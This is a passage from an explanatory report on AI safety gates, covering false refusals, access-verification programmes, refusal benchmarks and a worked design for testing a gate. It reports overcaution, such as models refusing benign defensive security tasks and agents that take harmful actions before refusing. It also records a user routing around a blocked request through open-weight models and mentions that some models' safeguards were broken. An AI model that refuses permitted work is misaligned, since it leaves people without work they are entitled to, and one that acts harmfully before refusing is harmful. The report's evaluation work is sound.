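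Õunapuu looked up the verification programme and objected to waiting several business days, handing over a passport or ID, and losing any data-retention exemption, with no guarantee of approval. But criminals can use models that have no safeguards, without asking permission. Õunapuu finished the job by using open-weight models hosted in the EU, such as GLM 5.3, to prove that the flaw was real, help fix it and verify the repair.

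The objection about retention is only partly right, because organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep zero data retention, while others must give it up to join. The complaint about waiting is fair even if Anthropic meets its two-day target. That is quick for a background check but a long time to leave a known flaw open, especially one that takes a single line to fix.

Õunapuu should not have needed to apply to make the repair. Anthropic tells users they don't need verification to review code or patch known issues. Checking whether a public exploit would work against the product probably does require Defense Access. The post doesn't include the exact request that triggered the gate, so the gate may have blocked either kind of work. A verification programme is a poor remedy for false refusals of benign work, since users have to do paperwork to make up for the classifier's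 mistake.

### Who counts as a defender or a researcher

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who qualifies, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion". OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, a vague standard that could favour well-known people. Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists requires a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution, according to the company's *Expanding support for scientists*. That rule doesn't govern access to Mythos, but it shows how easily a company's definition can leave out independent researchers.

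*Know Your Scientist* defends relying on institutions because they already vet staff through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics reviews. This avoids a lot of duplicate work, but it also excludes the people those institutions exclude. For open-source maintainers, a record of published fixes would be at least as relevant as a job title, and anyone could check it. Anthropic already relies on outside bodies to accredit testing firms, so it could also rely on a software foundation to vouch for maintainers.

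### The case for checking and monitoring

The companies' best reply is that attackers also use real accounts and false credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some misuse involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. The risk of theft also helps justify the programme's rule about replacing API keys. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, but under that rule it would have stopped working within seven days.

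Determined users can also disguise where they are and what they want. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, one researcher used an automatically generated account and virtual infrastructure in the United States to reach Claude from an unsupported region. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. An identity check would have made the generated account harder to use, but it might not have stopped a real virologist with a hidden purpose, so the companies also want records they can audit.

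People can get into both security programmes on their own. In *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, jakubfras describes being admitted to OpenAI's, and in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu reports enrolling in it before applying to Anthropic's. Anthropic approved Helton within days in April. However, people who write guides to an application process are probably more persistent than most.

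Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many people apply, what share it approves, how long decisions take or how many rejected applicants later succeed. Anthropic's admission that Red Team reviews are running late is the closest thing to a figure on delays. Without these numbers, outsiders can't tell whether Õunapuu was right to expect a slow and uncertain process.

### Appeals against restricted accounts

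Appeals can concern accounts as well as applications. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company may warn, slow down, suspend or ban users it suspects of breaking the rules. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes an appeals process, due to start in July, for accounts that Anthropic has flagged but not banned. Users may have to provide a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. Anthropic described this as an alternative to suspension and said it would affect only a small subset of users. Persona, the company that runs the checks, had already been criticised for how long it keeps data. A user flagged by mistake may therefore have to hand over sensitive documents to correct the company's error.

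After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and asked those users to verify again. But it assessed them under its current requirements and didn't guarantee that they would regain access, so an approved user who had done nothing wrong could lose it permanently.

### What happens to reports of false refusals

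When a user reports a false refusal, the company gets an example of a harmless request that its classifier scored too high. If reviewers agree, they can retrain the classifier on it, but they have to check that the new version still catches misuse before releasing it.

Improvements to a safety gate take too long to help someone with a job to finish. Users of Fable 5 waited from June to September for the security gate that cut interruptions by about 60%. Anthropic says the newer safeguards were a response to customers' feedback, but part of the improvement came from a policy change that allowed searches for software vulnerabilities on Fable. Even a perfect classifier would have blocked those searches under the old rules.

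The company also has good reason not to make an immediate exception for one person's text, since an attacker could report a harmful request as a mistake to get the same exception. The person reporting may also be unable to show what happened. OpenAI asks for the exact message, model, time and request ID, and a short, redacted description of the task, but tells users not to send secrets, private keys or exploit targets unless it specifically asks for them. In a cryptographic library, the passage that triggered the gate may itself be a key. If the user has zero data retention, the company may have no copy of the request to examine.

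## Testing whether a gate works

Users' reports can't show how well a gate works, because many people who meet a false refusal just switch models, and attackers who get through have no reason to tell anyone. A company has to run its own tests, measuring both the share of harmful requests the gate stops and the share of harmless requests it lets through. It needs both measures because a gate can get a perfect score on the first by blocking everything, or on the second by blocking nothing.

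Statisticians often combine the two scores into a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of harmful requests stopped − share of harmless requests blocked

Blocking everything and blocking nothing both give a J of 0, and a perfect gate gives 1. But J is a poor guide to where to set a threshold, because it gives a percentage point of either error the same weight, even when harmless requests are 10,000 times as common as harmful ones. In the earlier example with 10 million requests, the looser setting has a J of 0.945 (95% − 0.5%). The stricter one scores higher, at 0.96 (99% − 3%), although it blocks about 250,000 more harmless requests to stop 40 more harmful ones.

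### Published tests of refusal

XSTest, the first test devoted to false refusals, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. It has 450 prompts, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models. OR-Bench applied the same idea to about 80,000 prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes one set that models should answer and another that they should refuse.

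Many current tests measure only how well a gate blocks misuse. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had held under attack, while those of two other leading models were broken for under $300 each. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attack gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are useful, but a model that refused every request would score best on both tests.

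*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a single rate can be. It contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in whether the target is an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. Across 19 models, refusal rates on these 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the risk levels apart, with a J of 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching the riskiest prompts, so it was probably refusing more of the harmless ones.

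This test's weakness is its labels. One prompt in the riskiest group asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the first step towards a treatment. A model that refuses it gets a better J, but may have blocked useful medical research. Weidener and colleagues also included 15 prompts that every model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those.

The Safety Index, which the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December, measures both the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. It combines five tests, according to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026). Four are based on the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company developed the fifth to check whether refusals hold up against common ways of attacking safeguards. The index is a weighted mean of the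 two shares, with more weight on refusals because the harms are so serious.

The kind of mean used to combine the two rates can change which model ranks higher. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, an ordinary average gives a model that refuses everything 67 out of 100, while a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones gets 65. A harmonic mean avoids this because it falls to zero if either rate is zero. With any formula, anyone choosing a model should look at both rates as well as the combined score.

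The index starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it leaves out most dual-use work. A high score is therefore weak evidence about how a model will treat a penetration tester or a cryptographer.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services and open-weight models on local computers without classifiers, since a determined attacker could use them that way. It also examines refusals by the API and by the model separately. A company that wants to reduce false refusals needs to know which one refused, because retraining the model won't help if a classifier is at fault. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals had the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that Anthropic's API caused them, rather than each model's own reasoning.

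*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives another reason to distrust combined scores. It analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety tests and found that three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models. One factor was how strict a model was about refusing, so a model can do well on several safety tests just by refusing a lot.

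### What a refusal tells the user

Two refusals that count the same in these tests can leave users in very different positions. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a taxonomy of refusals that records whether the model did the task, what reason it gave if it didn't, and how it phrased the refusal. The researchers gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, checked GPT-5.5's labels against people's on 100 examples, and then had it label the 3,200 responses.

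The models did the whole task in 17% of cases, did part of it in 4% and declined in 77%. A safety filter blocked the request in the remaining 2%. Of the refusals written by the models, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the answer could do, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% claimed the model was unable to help. In 55% of refusals the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it supplied a safer alternative. The last figure is less certain than the others, because GPT-5.5's labels for safer alternatives matched the human ones only 83% of the time.

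Some of these reasons are more useful than others to a user with legitimate work. A user who gets no reason has to guess what to do next, but one who reads that the company's rules forbid the task knows to look for a verification programme or another tool.

All 200 prompts were harmful, so the results don't show how models explain false refusals. Li and colleagues also left the filter's blocks out of their taxonomy, although they describe such a block as in some ways "a maximally bare refusal". These are the blocks that interrupt users of Fable and Astra. A taxonomy for gates would need to record whether the notice identifies the passage that triggered the block and how much of the user's work survives.

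### What tests of single requests miss

Most of these tests send one request and grade one answer. Their prompts don't come with a repository full of fuzzers or a folder of encrypted test data, and a refusal doesn't put five hours of unfinished work at risk. But Weidener and colleagues note that one refusal in a chain of protein-design tools stops the whole chain. They also cite an earlier test of agents in which three of six leading models refused every task.

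Agents also make misuse harder to score. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave 735 harmful requests to 15 open-weight models working as agents in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access. It ran each request five times on each model. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models complied in about 15% of runs. In 29.5% of cases, a model eventually refused but had already taken an action. Scoring only the final message would count these cases as refusals and miss the actions.

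Counting a request as a failure if the model complies at least once in five attempts raises Arena's average from 15% to 28.8%. This is closer to what attackers experience, because they can try again. Repeating a request is still no substitute for writing new ones. The least strict model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. If each run had independently carried the same 44.2% chance of compliance, about 95% of the requests would have succeeded at least once in five attempts. Only 68.3% did, so the model must have complied with some requests almost every time and with others almost never.

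Running the agent's code is another improvement on reading its answer. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious coding requests, describes one called RedCode that runs the code in a sandbox. Testers can then distinguish a refusal from an attempt that failed because the code was wrong, so they don't mistake an incompetent model for a safe one.

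### Outside tests of Fable 5

Independent testers ran into Fable 5's gates around its launch in June 2026. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured.

When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 on its general index of AI ability, it found that Opus 4.8 had answered roughly 8% of the tasks, and it published a single score that combined both models' answers. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks and scored those separately. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over. Part of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, since the gate mostly blocked science tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified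 tests because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions for 30 days.

These scores show what customers got that month. They don't measure what Fable 5 can do without a gate, and they go out of date quickly because Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared offensive and defensive security work. In the offensive half, agents had three attempts at each of 39 puzzles, which involved breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, while the older GPT-5.5 refused 7 and solved 94.1% of the puzzles. In the defensive half, agents investigated records of simulated attacks on a fictional company. Fable 5 refused 5 of 93 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused none.

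An attack on a practice system couldn't hurt anyone, but solving the puzzles requires exploit development, which Anthropic deliberately blocks on Fable. The 117 refusals are what the safety margin is meant to produce. The five refusals of defensive tasks are harder to justify, because Anthropic classes incident response as benign.

Refusals can also distort other measures. Sol had the lowest cost per solved puzzle in the comparison, at $0.42, because it stopped work on nearly all the others before they had cost much. Refusal rates also depend on how testers count. Kassianik and colleagues counted an offensive attempt as refused only if it also failed, but counted a defensive attempt as refused if a refusal appeared anywhere in it, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

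### How Inspect records refusals and fallbacks

Kassianik and colleagues ran their tests in Inspect, AISI's software for evaluating AI models. By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary answer, so the task usually scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed. AISI's *Fallbacks* page explains how testers can have Inspect report an error instead, or let another Claude model answer.

Inspect saves the policy area and explanation that Anthropic's API gives for a refusal. For a fallback, it saves the model the tester asked for, the model that answered and the number of switches in each task. It also marks where in the conversation one model took over from the other.

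Testers have to read these logs carefully. When a fallback succeeds, Anthropic's API doesn't report which policy area caused the original refusal, so testers who want to know have to run some tasks with fallback off. Inspect also counts later requests as fallbacks when the API sends them straight to the second model without a gate firing, but it leaves their list of handoffs empty. A tester who didn't check that list could mistake one block followed by 40 automatic switches for 41 blocks.

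### A test that a team could run

Suppose a company wants to test a new security gate before releasing it. Its reviewers first decide what should happen to each request: answer it, block it, or accept either because it falls in the safety margin. They have to do this before seeing any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call an awkward false refusal a deliberate one. They report requests in the margin separately and don't count them as errors. The remaining material has four parts:

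- **300 matched pairs.** Both requests use the same vocabulary and need similar skills, but only one is harmful. For example, one asks the model to confirm a timing leak in the user's own library with a test key, and the other to recover the private key of a bank's server. The harmful request shouldn't announce a bad motive, because models already catch most of those.
- **600 harmless requests with alarming words.** These include JSON payloads, loops that break, commit hashes and the blue-team requests that models refused in the study of student defenders.
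- **200 legitimate agent sessions.** Each lasts about four hours and uses a real repository. Of these, 40 involve compilers or cryptographic libraries, and the rest are ordinary software projects.
- **50 harmful agent sessions.** Each divides an attack into steps that look innocent on their own, and runs in a sandbox.

The team runs each request five times. A harmful request counts as missed if any attempt gets through, and a harmless one counts as blocked if any attempt fails. The team runs the legitimate sessions with the gate on and again with it off, to separate blocks from the model's own mistakes. For each step, the log records which model answered, whether the model or a classifier refused, the category, the file involved, what work survived and how long the user took to continue.

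The team also needs to know how far chance could have affected the results. If it finds an error in a share p of n cases, the 95% confidence interval runs between

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

This is the Wilson interval, which works well even when errors are rare. n is the number of different requests, not the number of runs, because repeating a request adds much less information. The gate passes a measure if the whole interval is below the limit and fails if the observed rate is above it. Otherwise, the result is unproven. The numbers below are invented.

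| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in pairs missed | 9 of 300 (3.0%) | 1.6% to 5.6% | 6% | Pass |
| Harmless requests in pairs blocked | 6 of 300 (2.0%) | 0.9% to 4.3% | 5% | Pass |
| Requests with alarming words blocked | 24 of 600 (4.0%) | 2.7% to 5.9% | 6% | Pass |
| Harmful sessions that succeeded | 2 of 50 (4.0%) | 1.1% to 13.5% | 10% | Unproven |
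| Legitimate sessions interrupted | 30 of 200 (15.0%) | 10.7% to 20.6% | 10% | Fail |
| Hours lost in legitimate sessions | 33 of 800 (4.1%) | about 2% to 6% | 3% | Fail |

This gate looks excellent on single requests, and a company that tested nothing else would release it. Its J on the matched pairs is 0.95, and it handles both requests correctly in at least 285 of the 300 pairs.

Hours lost are the extra time a job takes because of the gate, including any time a person spends on repairs. Of the 30 interrupted sessions, 18 resumed after ten minutes each, losing 3 hours in total. Nine had to restart and lost 2 hours each, for a total of 18. The other three never finished, so the team counts their combined 12 hours of planned work as lost. The interval for hours lost is based on how much the loss varied between sessions. It would be wider if several sessions used the same repository, since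 the same file could stop them all.

The average does not show how the lost time is distributed among users. Suppose 27 of the 30 interruptions, including every restart and every unfinished job, happened in the 40 compiler and cryptography sessions. Those users lost 32.5 of their 160 hours, or about 20%, while everyone else lost half an hour out of 640. The company should set a limit on lost time for each group of users as well as for the total.

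### Results that should block a release

The company should not release the model if the gate fails on harmful sessions, or if the result is inconclusive and the possible harm is severe. Here the company needs more harmful sessions. If it ran 200 and the failure rate stayed at 4%, the upper end of the interval would fall to 7.7%, which is within the limit. For biological weapons, an average is the wrong measure, and one complete success by an attacker should stop the release. Even zero failures in 300 attempts would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1%.

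A failure on the harmless side should block this version of the gate, but that doesn't mean releasing the model without one. The company could retrain the classifier on compiler and cryptography repositories, then repeat the test with new repositories. Hourly saved states would help in the meantime. If they cut the loss from each restart to half an hour, the total time lost would fall from 33 hours to 19.5, even if the three unfinished jobs still failed. If the company releases the gate anyway, it should first tell people who work on compilers and cryptography that the model isn't suitable for their work.

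The company should also hold the release if it can't tell from its logs which model wrote an answer, or if the gate can weaken an answer without telling the user. In either case, some of the damage won't appear in the records, so nobody can measure the hours lost.

Testing has to continue after release, since every change to a classifier can introduce new errors. Running hundreds of four-hour sessions each time would be slow and expensive. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions could reproduce a model's score on several safety tests, and that their method could detect when a company had changed the model behind an API. The team could use a short daily check of this kind to decide when to repeat the full test. The check would have to include some of the repositories that caused trouble before, because single questions would have missed the worst fault in this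 gate.
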